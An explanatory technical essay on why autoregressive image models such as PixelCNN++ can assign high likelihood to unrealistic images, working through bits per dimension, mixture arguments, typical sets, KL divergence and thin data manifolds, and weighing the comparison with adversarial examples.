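# Why autoregressive image models assign high likelihood to unrealistic images, and the analogy with adversarial examples

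## How an autoregressive image model scores an image

An autoregressive image model is a neural network that predicts an image one number at a time. A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for its red, green and blue. The model goes through these numbers in a fixed order and, at each step, assigns a probability to every value the next number could take. It can generate new images by drawing each number at random from these predictions, and it can compute the exact probability of any given image. Many image generators cannot compute such a probability. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), for example, train a generator against a second network that is trained to tell generated images from real ones, and they give no usable probability for the images they generate.

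Researchers have found many exceptions to the expectation that a model trained on photographs will give high probability to photographs and low probability to everything else. *Improved Autoregressive Modeling with Distribution Smoothing* (Meng, Song and colleagues, 2021) compares one kind of exception, the unrealistic images that such models generate, to adversarial examples, which are inputs that make an image classifier confidently wrong. Judging this comparison requires knowing how an autoregressive model calculates an image's probability.

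### The chain rule

For an image $x$ made of $D$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_D$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one number given all the numbers before it. This factorization is exact for every distribution and every ordering, and the approximation comes from using a network to supply the factors. Because the probabilities at each step add up to 1, the probabilities of all possible images also add up to 1. The model can therefore raise the probability of one image only by lowering the total probability of the others.

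*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) introduced two designs, PixelRNN and PixelCNN, that applied this approach to small colour photographs. Both use raster order, which runs row by row from the top and left to right within each row, and both predict red, then green, then blue within each pixel. PixelCNN is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image. A mask sets some connections to zero so that each prediction depends only on values earlier in the order.

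### One prediction in PixelCNN++

Meng and colleagues ran their image experiments on PixelCNN++, a successor to PixelCNN that Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built at OpenAI. For a pixel in the middle of an image, the network takes as input pixels above it and to its left, and outputs a few parameters that determine the probabilities of the pixel's three colour values.

The older PixelCNN output 256 separate probabilities for each colour value, and had to learn from data that 127 and 128 are neighbours. PixelCNN++ has this built in. It treats the colour value as a continuous intensity rounded to the nearest whole number, and describes the intensity by a mixture of logistic curves, which are bell-shaped and look much like normal curves. Curve $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $s_k$, and the probability of the value $v$ is

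$$P(v) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left[ \sigma\!\left(\frac{v + 0.5 - \mu_k}{s_k}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{v - 0.5 - \mu_k}{s_k}\right) \right], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The bracket is the area under curve $k$ between $v - 0.5$ and $v + 0.5$. For $v = 0$ the area extends down to minus infinity, and for $v = 255$ it extends up to plus infinity, so no probability falls outside the valid range. Salimans and colleagues found that about five curves are enough.

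Suppose one curve has all the weight, with centre 128 and width 2. The value 128 then gets a probability of 12.4 per cent and the value 140 about 0.12 per cent. If the width is 0.1 instead, 128 gets 98.7 per cent and 140 around $10^{-50}$, so a narrow curve gives a pixel a much higher probability when it is centred on the right value. A well-trained network will output narrow curves where the neighbouring pixels nearly determine the value, as in a clear sky, and wide ones in foliage.

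The model scores the three colours of a pixel together. It starts with red, then shifts the centres of the green curves in proportion to the red value, and the centres of the blue curves in proportion to the red and green values. All three colours share one choice of mixture component, so the probability of the pixel is a sum over components. Each term is the component's weight times its probabilities for red, for green given red, and for blue given red and green. The probability of the image is the product of these pixel probabilities.

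### Training on real pixels, sampling on generated ones

Training follows the principle of maximum likelihood. Given $N$ training images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, it adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\!\left(x^{(n)}\right)$$

as large as possible. The logarithm turns the product over colour values into a sum, so every value in every training image contributes its own term. The context in each of those terms consists of real pixels from a real photograph. Since the whole photograph is available from the start, the network can compute all the terms in parallel, and it scores a new image in the same way.

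The training objective is computed only on photographs, so it does not directly penalise the model for assigning probability to unrealistic images. It does so only indirectly, because the total probability is fixed and any probability assigned to unrealistic images leaves less for the photographs.

To sample an image, the model instead draws the first pixel, feeds it back as input, draws the second, and continues until the image is full. A 32 by 32 image takes 1,024 sequential steps. After the first step, the model predicts each pixel only from pixels it has already drawn. If an early draw creates a context unlike any in the training set, the later predictions depend on that context and errors can compound. Meng and colleagues attribute poor samples partly to this compounding and partly to the steep densities that arise when natural images fill only a thin region of pixel space.

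### Bits per dimension

The probability of any particular photograph is absurdly small, so researchers report it on a logarithmic scale and divide by the size of the image:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

A lower score, in bits per colour value, means that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ of these values. As van den Oord and colleagues point out, the score is also the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each value, apart from a small overhead.

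These models are usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. PixelCNN++ averages 2.92 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test images, which were not used in training. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average is $2.92 \times 3{,}072 \approx 8{,}970$ bits per image, or a probability of about $2^{-8970}$. *Autoregressive Models* (Dalal, Li and Taori, 2019) reports 0.008 bits per dimension for a completely black image under a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, which is $0.008 \times 3{,}072 \approx 25$ bits for the whole image.

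| Image and model | Bits per dimension | Bits for the whole image | Typical probability of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any image, all 256 values equally likely | 8.00 | 24,576 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 test images, PixelCNN | 3.14 | 9,646 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 test images, PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | 8,970 | 13% |
| All-black image, PixelCNN++ | 0.008 | 25 | 99.4% |

The last column is the geometric mean. Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to very large ratios in probability. An image that scores 0.1 bits per dimension better than another is $2^{307}$, or about $10^{92}$, times as probable.

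Most of the score depends on how well the model predicts each pixel from nearby pixels. Salimans and colleagues built versions of PixelCNN++ that predicted each pixel from only a small window, 11 pixels wide and 5 high above it plus 5 pixels to its left. The best of them reached 3.07 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 2.92 for the full model, but its samples had no global structure. This suggests that the total depends rather little on whether a picture shows a horse or a brown smear, even though the difference matters a great deal to a person.

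Normalizing flows, another kind of density model, turn images into simple noise with an invertible function. They usually treat colour values as continuous, so they output a probability density instead of a probability. A density can exceed 1, and a model can raise its score without limit by placing narrow spikes of density exactly on the whole-number colour values. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the standard fix of first adding random noise between 0 and 1 to every colour value. The average log-density on the noisy images then cannot exceed the average log-probability that the same model implies for the original images, which makes the two kinds of score comparable.

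Researchers measure how samples look separately from likelihood, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They run real and generated images through an image-recognition network called Inception, fit a multidimensional Gaussian to the features of each set, and compute the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower FID is better. FID is still the standard, though Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, describe cases in which individual images get better while FID gets worse.

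Likelihood and FID can rank models in opposite order. Meng and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 comparison in which PixelCNN++ has a better likelihood than Glow, a normalizing flow (2.92 against 3.35 bits per dimension), but a worse FID (54.25 against 46.90). *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) also finds that models with better likelihood often have slightly worse FID.

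### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a classifier labelled correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would alter the label. The altered pictures looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled them ostriches. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the standard definition, an input made by a small, deliberately worst-case change to a real one, for which the model outputs "an incorrect answer with high confidence". In one of their tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled 87.15 per cent of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent. The definition has changed little since, and *Most Convolutional Networks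 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation.

### The 2021 claim

In work presented at ICLR 2021, Meng and colleagues observe that the unrealistic images an autoregressive model generates "often are assigned high-likelihoods by the autoregressive model", although one would intuitively expect the likelihoods to be low. Such an image resembles an adversarial example, since in both cases the model is confident and wrong. The comparison also motivates their remedy, which borrows the idea of adding random noise from a defence for classifiers.

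The claim that these models assign high likelihood to unrealistic images is hard to make precise. A classifier's mistake on a photograph is easy to identify because the photograph has a correct label. A density model outputs a number for an image, such as 8,970 bits, and nobody knows the correct number to compare it with. The paper doesn't report likelihoods for individual samples or specify what "high" is relative to.

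"Unrealistic image with high likelihood" can also describe three quite different situations.

Meng and colleagues describe unrealistic samples, which are images that the model itself drew at random and that look wrong to people. If nine in ten samples look wrong, the model assigns about nine tenths of its probability to such images. Each one could still be less probable than a typical photograph if there are far more wrong-looking images than good ones.

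**Unrealistic images from elsewhere** are taken from another source or made by hand, then given to the model to score. The all-black image is an example. At 25 bits, it is vastly more probable than any ordinary photograph, but PixelCNN++ would still generate it only about once in tens of millions of samples. So a model can give a high score to an image from elsewhere and still practically never generate anything like it.

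A search for high-likelihood images starts from one image and changes its pixels step by step in whatever direction should raise the likelihood. Dalal and colleagues tried this with PixelCNN++. This method comes closest to the way Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples. It probes the extremes of the likelihood, which may be far from anything random sampling would reach.

### High compared with what

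Even within one kind of model, a likelihood is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. Dalal and colleagues report that PixelCNN++ averages about 0.8 bits per dimension on test images of handwritten digits. The average on CIFAR-10 is 2.92, so a score of 2 would be poor for a digit but excellent for a photograph.

The most natural comparison is with test images from the same source as the training data. Training images are unsuitable because the model may have memorised them. When Salimans and colleagues switched off dropout, a technique that guards against such memorisation, their model scored below 2.0 bits per dimension on its training images and above 6.0 on test images, and its samples were poor. Almost any image would have looked improbable compared with those training images, but might have looked likely compared with the test images.

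One can also compare a sample with other samples from the same model. The average score of a model's samples is the model's entropy, which is fixed, and a typical sample scores near that average whether or not it looks like anything recognizable. So it is not surprising in itself that a bad sample has about the same likelihood as other samples. Checking whether bad samples score worse than good ones is more informative.

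The best way to judge whether a model's likelihood for an image is wrong is to compare it with the true density, meaning the probability with which the real source of photographs would produce that image. Suppose a smeared, meaningless sample scores 3.2 bits per dimension. It is then about 860 bits less likely under the model than the average CIFAR-10 test image, which scores 2.92. But if a camera would essentially never produce the sample, its true probability could be thousands of bits lower still, in which case the model's likelihood is far too high. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so a direct check is possible only with artificial distributions, where the experimenter writes down the formula.

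## What likelihood theory allows

Some mismatches between an image's likelihood and how realistic it looks would occur even in a perfect model. Others require a flaw, but one so small that it barely changes the usual likelihood score. Simple arithmetic can explain much about both kinds, using PixelCNN++ as a reference, which encodes an average CIFAR-10 photograph in 8,970 bits.

### Bad samples at almost no cost

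Theis and colleagues describe how a model with an excellent likelihood can produce terrible samples, an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let $p$ be a very good density model and let $q$ be white noise, in which every colour value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255. Build a third model that draws from $p$ one time in a hundred and from $q$ the rest of the time:

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x).$$

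Ninety-nine per cent of its samples are static. But $q(x)$ is never negative, so for every image

$$\log m(x) \ge \log\big(0.01\,p(x)\big) = \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

The loss is at most $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats per image (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). That is 6.64 bits, or about 0.002 bits per dimension, which a results table with two decimals would usually not show. PixelCNN++ beats PixelCNN by 676 bits per image, about a hundred times as much.

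The mixture can also be written as an autoregressive model, since the chain rule applies to any distribution. Its predictions for the next colour value blend those of $p$ and $q$, weighted by how well each has predicted the values so far. On a real photograph, each colour value shifts the blend towards $p$ by about 5 bits on average (8 minus 2.92), and $q$ starts with an advantage of only $\log_2 99 = 6.6$ bits. After a few pixels the blend is almost all $p$, so a pixel-by-pixel test on photographs would show excellent predictions nearly everywhere. In sampling, the first pixels usually come from $q$, so the blend becomes almost all $q$ and the rest of the image is noise. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in missing pixels and removing noise, where the mixture would do about as well as $p$ alone.

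The converse case is a lookup table that stores the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and returns one at random. Its samples are flawless. It gives each stored image a probability of 1 in 50,000, or 15.6 bits, and every other image a probability of zero, so its likelihood on the test set is zero. If the lookup table replaces $q$ in the mixture, the new mixture returns a real photograph 99 per cent of the time, and its test likelihood is again within 0.002 bits per dimension of that of $p$. Mixing can therefore make a density model's samples terrible or nearly perfect while barely changing its test likelihood.

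Maximum likelihood penalizes a model heavily for giving real photographs almost no probability, but only lightly for giving probability to unrealistic images. The first penalty has no upper limit, whereas putting half the model's probability on unrealistic images lowers its log-likelihood by only one bit per photograph. Theis and colleagues show the effect in a small experiment, fitting a single round Gaussian to data from several separate clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit stretched over all the data and covered the empty space in between. Two other criteria, one of them related to the training of GANs, gave a Gaussian that covered one cluster and missed the rest.

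All of this explains bad samples, but not bad samples with high likelihood, because white noise spreads its probability over an enormous number of images and each gets a tiny share. Under the mixture, a noise image has a negative log-likelihood of about 24,576 bits, compared with about 8,977 for an average photograph, so anyone who looked at the likelihoods would spot the bad samples at once.

If $q$ instead spreads its probability evenly over $2^{8970}$ meaningless textures, a set about as varied as photographs, the bound is the same. Photographs still take at most 8,977 bits to encode, but each bad sample now takes 8,970. The mixture argument allows both cases, but it gives no reason to expect this one from a trained network.

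### A few images with enormous probability

A junk component with very few members behaves differently. If 1,024 ($2^{10}$) flat images, each a single colour, equally share a total weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, then each has probability $2^{-20}/2^{10} = 2^{-30}$, or a negative log-likelihood of 30 bits. The probability of each photograph is multiplied by $1 - 2^{-20}$, which raises its negative log-likelihood by 0.0000014 bits. No benchmark could detect that increase, and it would take about a million samples to see one flat image.

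A single model that generates flat images, photographs and white noise shows that the probability of a single image is a poor indicator of how often images of its kind appear. The table treats all photographs as equally likely, which is crude but doesn't affect the conclusion.

| Component | Total weight | Number of images | Bits for each image | How often a sample comes from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
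| Flat images | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{10}$ | 30 | 1 in a million |
| Photographs | 1% | $2^{8970}$ | 8,977 | 1 in 100 |
| White noise | 99% | $2^{24576}$ | 24,576 | 99 in 100 |

An image model can rarely sample the images it assigns the highest likelihood, because less likely images can be far more numerous. A region's total probability is the number of images in it times their average probability, and in a space of $2^{24576}$ images, differences in number can easily outweigh differences in average probability.

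Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, worked this out for language models, where people had noticed that the single most probable output (the mode) is often empty or repetitive. They take $N$ good outputs, all equally likely, and replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data with $M$ bad ones, also equally likely. Each bad output has probability $\epsilon/M$ and each good one $(1-\epsilon)/N$, so the bad ones become the most probable as soon as

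$$\epsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}.$$

With 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, the contamination must exceed one third before a bad translation is more probable than every good one. With $2^{100}$ good abstracts for a scientific paper and 10 bad ones, the threshold is only $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a model that has learned the distribution perfectly must assign a bad abstract a higher likelihood than every good one, even though it will produce a bad one only once in a trillion samples. For photographs, with $N = 2^{8970}$ and $M = 2^{10}$, the threshold is $2^{-8960}$, so practically any chance of a blank frame makes blank frames the most probable images.

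Their searches of real language models support this. In a Chinese-to-English translation model, the most probable translation was the empty one for 57.7 per cent of the sentences. This happened more often with longer sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation fell with length, because the number of valid translations grew faster. When the search was restricted to outputs of a given, sufficient length, the most probable one was nearly always a good sentence. The same reasoning suggests that flat images should stand out more in larger pictures, since the negative log-likelihood of a photograph grows with the number of pixels and that of a blank frame need not.

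None of this shows that a particular high likelihood is correct. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) states that the model is to blame if the training distribution itself doesn't imply the result. Yoshida and colleagues blame the model in one case, where their story-completion model gave the empty ending a probability of four or five in ten thousand. They judged its training data too clean to justify that. The 25 bits that Dalal and colleagues measured for an all-black image correspond to one image in 33 million. That frequency may well be too low for an archive of every picture taken by phones, including those taken accidentally in a pocket. It looks too high for CIFAR-10, which is a selection of animals and vehicles, though nobody can check such a low frequency on 60,000 images.

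A component that appears once in a million draws cannot account for the unrealistic samples that Meng and colleagues describe, because people see those on an ordinary sheet of samples.

### Typical sets

The most probable member of a distribution can be unlike its typical samples, even when no junk is mixed into the distribution. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of good 100-word stories in which each word independently has a one in ten chance of a spelling error. The most probable stories have no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. But the average story has ten errors, and the chance of a story having none is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

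Coin flips show the same effect more starkly. Take 1,000 flips of a coin that gives 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The most probable sequence is all zeros, and it costs

$$-1000 \log_2 0.9 = 152 \text{ bits}.$$

A sequence with the expected 100 ones costs

$$-900 \log_2 0.9 - 100 \log_2 0.1 = 469 \text{ bits},$$

so it is $2^{317}$ times less probable. But there are about $2^{464}$ sequences with exactly 100 ones and only one with none. About 95 per cent of all draws have between 81 and 119 ones and cost between 409 and 529 bits. Nobody will ever see the all-zeros sequence.

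The 469 bits are the distribution's entropy, the average cost of its own draws:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

The typical set is the set of outcomes whose cost is close to the entropy. For a single image of $D$ values and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, it contains every $x$ with

$$\frac{1}{D}\Big|{-\log p(x)} - H(p)\Big| \le \epsilon.$$

When $D$ is large and the values are independent, as the flips are, nearly all the probability lies in this set, by the law of large numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to image models and built a test on it in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. *SCOPED* (2025), a method for recognising foreign images with diffusion models, uses the same definition for single images.

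Their standard illustration is a Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues centre one on the uniform grey image, with independent noise on every colour value. Measure distance $r$ from the grey image in standard deviations. The log-density is then a constant minus $r^2/2$, so it is highest at the grey image itself. But $r^2$ is a sum of 3,072 squared noise values, each averaging 1, so samples have $r^2 \approx 3{,}072$ and lie about 55.4 standard deviations from the centre. Few fall more than one or two standard deviations nearer or farther. Their log-density is lower than that of the grey image by

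$$\frac{3{,}072}{2} = 1{,}536 \text{ nats},$$

which is about 2,216 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension. The grey image has by far the highest density, and no sample resembles it, because the volume available at a distance $r$ grows like $r^{3071}$ and swamps the fall in density.

This matters when people search for high-likelihood images. Gradient ascent on the likelihood moves away from the shell and towards the centre, even in a perfect model. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found that the high-density regions of diffusion models contain blurry and cartoon-like images that ordinary sampling never produced. So an odd-looking image with the highest likelihood isn't by itself evidence that training went wrong.

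An image can also have a typical likelihood without being typical in the everyday sense. In the Gaussian example, brightening every value of the grey image by exactly one standard deviation gives another flat grey image. It has $r^2 = 3{,}072$, and so the same density as a typical noisy sample, but the model will never generate it. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, points out more generally that a typical sample must match the distribution on many statistics, of which likelihood is only one.

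The coin-flip picture may also only partly apply to photographs. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, and a clear sky gets a much higher log-likelihood than a hedge. A good model's samples should therefore vary widely in log-likelihood, and the theorem for independent values doesn't guarantee that they fall in a narrow range. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typicality as a conjecture about image models. They were encouraged by a model of clothing pictures that gave the all-black image the highest density of any image they tried but never generated it.

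### What a model's own samples score

How should a model's samples score, compared with real photographs? Write $P$ for the true distribution of photographs and $m$ for the model, and suppose that the images to be scored come from some source $Q$. Their average cost under the model is

$$-\sum_x Q(x)\log m(x) = -\sum_x Q(x)\log Q(x) + \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{m(x)}.$$

The right-hand side adds and subtracts $\log Q(x)$. Its first sum is the entropy of the source, $H(Q)$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,m)$, which measures how badly $m$ describes $Q$ and is zero only when they are identical. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this identity to explain why simple images from other sources can receive such high likelihoods. The 1,024 flat images have an entropy of 10 bits. Their KL divergence under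 the mixture in the table is 20 bits, which is large for such a small set, but the total is still only 30 bits.

For test photographs, $Q = P$ and the average cost is $H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m)$. For the model's own samples, $Q = m$, the KL term vanishes, and the average cost is $H(m)$. This holds for every model, good or bad. The two averages coincide when

$$H(m) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m).$$

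A perfect model satisfies this, since then $m = P$, but so do many imperfect ones. One example is a Gaussian fitted to a large set of photographs by matching their mean $\mu$ and their full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how every pair of colour values varies together. The log-density of an image $x$ is a constant minus half of $(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. The quadratic term averages exactly 3,072 over both the photographs and the Gaussian's samples, because both have the same mean and covariance. The samples therefore have the same average log-density as the photographs, even though they look like coloured fog and contain no objects.

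An autoregressive network comes close to this for a similar reason. PixelCNN gets its 256 probabilities for each colour value from a softmax, which exponentiates a set of scores and rescales them to add up to 1. Training can multiply all the scores by a common factor $\beta$, which makes every prediction sharper or vaguer. At the best setting a small change in $\beta$ brings no gain, and differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to $\beta$ gives

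$$-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log m(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{D} H\big(m(\,\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big) \quad \text{on average over training photographs.}$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for the values before $x_i$. The left side is the negative log-likelihood of the photographs, and the right side is the uncertainty in the network's predictions on them. So when a network is trained to its optimum, its uncertainty on real photographs matches its loss on average. PixelCNN++ can adjust the width of its predicted distributions, so something similar should roughly hold for it too, and for test images if the network hasn't memorised its training set.

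A sample's average negative log-likelihood is also a sum of prediction uncertainties, but the network makes those predictions from pixels it has already generated. Any gap between samples and photographs therefore depends on whether the network is more or less certain in generated contexts than in real ones. The mathematics allows sampling to drift either into smooth, repetitive areas, which would give samples higher likelihoods than photographs, or into clutter, which would give them lower ones.

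Likelihood theory allows a model's samples to average far more or far fewer bits than photographs. The mixture of photographs and white noise has an entropy of about 24,420 bits, so its samples average far more than the 8,977 bits of a photograph. A half-and-half mixture of a perfect model of photographs and the 1,024 flat images has the opposite gap. Photographs take one more bit than under the perfect model, but the mixture's samples average about 4,490 bits, half as many as a photograph. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends comparing the likelihoods of samples with those of the training data to check for poor fit. A large gap does reveal poor fit, but a small gap proves little, as the Gaussian shows.

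Meng and colleagues state that unrealistic samples often get high likelihoods. If "high" means about as high as a photograph's, we should expect this from a well-trained model whose generated contexts are roughly as predictable as real ones, whatever the samples look like. If it means higher than the likelihoods of photographs, or of the model's better-looking samples, it would be a substantive finding that someone would have to measure.

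If "high" means higher than the image's true probability, the claim is true of every imperfect model. Averaged over the model's own samples,

$$\sum_x m(x)\,\big[\log m(x) - \log P(x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,P) > 0.$$

A model overrates its own samples on average because sampling favours the images it overrates. It rarely underrates them by much. The ratio $P(x)/m(x)$ averages at most 1 over the model's samples, so fewer than 0.1 per cent of them can have a likelihood more than 10 bits (a factor of 1,024) too low, while any number can be thousands of bits too high. On real photographs, the model underrates the images by an average of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m)$. These results would also hold for the coloured fog, which nobody would call adversarial.

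Average log-likelihoods are less informative about individual images, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often pairs of images, one from each of two sources, follow the ranking of the averages. If the average difference in log-likelihood between paired images is four times its standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 93.75 per cent of pairs follow that ranking.

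They also concede a weakness in the entropy explanation. If the foreign images are impossible under $P$, a perfect model gives them zero probability and therefore infinite code length, however simple they are. Real models give them finite and often short code lengths, so poor fit may be part of the explanation. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs makes every image possible. That is true, but a possible image can still have a true probability of $2^{-20000}$, and a model that encoded it in 25 bits would be badly wrong.

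*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tests the role of entropy by adding noise to the foreign images, which raises their entropy. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, likelihood alone separated these images from the training distribution almost perfectly. This result fits the entropy account but doesn't isolate entropy, because added noise can also make the images a worse match for the model, and the experimenters had no control over that mismatch.

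### Describing the same images differently

Le Lan and Dinh have a more basic objection to reading anything into a high density. A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible function $f$ turns each image $x$ into a new description $z = f(x)$, the density becomes

$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

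The determinant is the factor by which $f$ stretches volume near $x$. Suppose brightness $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 but is recorded as $z = x^2$. The density of $z$ is $1/(2x)$, which is 5 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.56 at $x = 0.9$. The darker value now has nine times the density of the brighter one, though the scenes and their frequencies are the same. Likewise, if the Gaussian above is described by direction and distance from the centre, the density along the distance coordinate peaks at the shell instead of at the grey image.

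They show that a change of coordinates can greatly alter densities. Any continuous autoregressive model provides a map that replaces each value with its cumulative probability given the earlier values. In those coordinates the density equals 1 everywhere, so every image is equally likely and equally typical. They also prove that, under mild conditions, changing a single coordinate can give every point any desired density. With two or more dimensions, a suitable map can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

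Le Lan and Dinh grant that people rarely distort their inputs on purpose, but they point out that cameras and image processing apply transformations of their own, for reasons unrelated to which pictures are unusual. This counts against the objection that pixel values are the natural coordinates for images and that nobody picks such contrived ones.

Most of the argument does not apply to discrete pixel values. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to a finite set of images, and relabelling the images does not change those probabilities. If the model scores the all-black image at 25 bits, that score is the same in any lossless file format. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't apply directly here. Normalizing flows trained with the standard added noise also avoid part of the problem, because the noise ties their scores to one fixed grid of colour values.

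Likelihood still depends on the choice of grid, which determines which light intensities count as the same number. If a different encoding gave dark tones twice as many levels, a dark, grainy photograph would fall into one of up to $2^{3072}$ finer versions of itself, and each version could require as many as 3,072 more bits. The change in encoding alone could therefore add up to one bit per dimension, a third of a typical CIFAR-10 score. Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with single pixels, in which white and each near-black colour have a density of about $10^{-3}$ and one dark grey has a density of $10^{-4}$. A viewer sees a few white specks on black and takes the white for the anomaly, but a density threshold picks out the grey, which a viewer would hardly notice.

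The ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinate system, because the volume factor appears in both and cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason, but note that someone still has to choose the second density. One such ratio is $m(x)/P(x)$, the model's likelihood divided by the true one, so a model that assigns too high a likelihood to its own samples does so in every coordinate system.

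## Thin data, steep densities and compounding errors

Meng and colleagues propose two causes for poor samples: steep densities around thin data, and errors that compound during sampling. Experimenters can check both on small artificial distributions, whose true density they know. Either cause could put probability on unrealistic images, but that alone would not give those images high likelihoods.

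### A thin ring

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) used 20 dimensions in its image experiments, which is close to published estimates for common datasets. The pixel space of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

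Meng and colleagues illustrate the consequence in two dimensions. Their points lie around a circle of radius 1, and the distance $r$ from the centre follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$. The radial profile

$$g(r) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-1)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

peaks at 39.9 and is steepest one standard deviation from the peak, where its slope is

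$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2\pi e}} = \frac{0.242}{\sigma^2} \approx 2{,}420.$$

Spreading the profile around the circle divides it by about $2\pi$, so the steepest slope of the two-dimensional density, which is its Lipschitz constant, is about 385. Halving the ring's thickness quadruples this constant. The density is about 3,000 times lower at a distance of 0.04 from the ring than on it, and roughly $e^{5000}$ times lower near the centre. The ring is thin in only one direction, whereas photographs would be thin in about 3,050 if the estimate of 20 dimensions is about right.

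Steepness alone is not a major obstacle. A single normal curve of width 0.01 has the same maximum slope of 2,420, and any model with an adjustable width can fit it exactly. The ring is harder to fit because of its shape. An autoregressive model predicts the horizontal coordinate $x_1$ first and then the vertical coordinate $x_2$. When $x_1 = 0$, $x_2$ is close to either $-1$ or $1$. The two possible values are about $\pm 0.44$ at $x_1 = 0.9$ and $\pm 0.14$ at $x_1 = 0.99$, and they merge near $x_1 = 1$. The network has to output two narrow peaks whose positions change faster and faster as $x_1$ approaches $\pm 1$.

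### Each prediction as a one-dimensional flow

Meng and colleagues treat each prediction of a continuous autoregressive model as a one-dimensional normalizing flow. The flow is the cumulative probability $u = F(v)$ of a value $v$ given its context. It turns values into uniform noise between 0 and 1, and its inverse $F^{-1}$ turns noise into samples. The slope of $F$ is the density, so the slope of $F^{-1}$ is one divided by the density.

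On the ring at $x_1 = 0$, the sample has to jump from $-1$ to $1$ as $u$ passes one half. If $F^{-1}$ is continuous and its slope never exceeds $M$, the jump takes up an interval of $u$ at least $2/M$ long. Every $u$ in that interval produces a sample inside the ring, where there should be none. With $M = 100$, that is about 2 per cent of samples.

Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019), in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*, prove a general version. They measure a map $f$ by its bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest $M$ for which

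$$\frac{1}{M}\,\|z - z'\| \le \|f(z) - f(z')\| \le M\,\|z - z'\|$$

for every pair of points. Suppose that no continuous map with a continuous inverse can turn the region occupied by the noise into the region occupied by the data, as with a disc and a ring. A flow can then approach the data distribution only if its constant grows without limit. A corollary covers data that are merely concentrated near such a region, which includes a ring with blurred edges.

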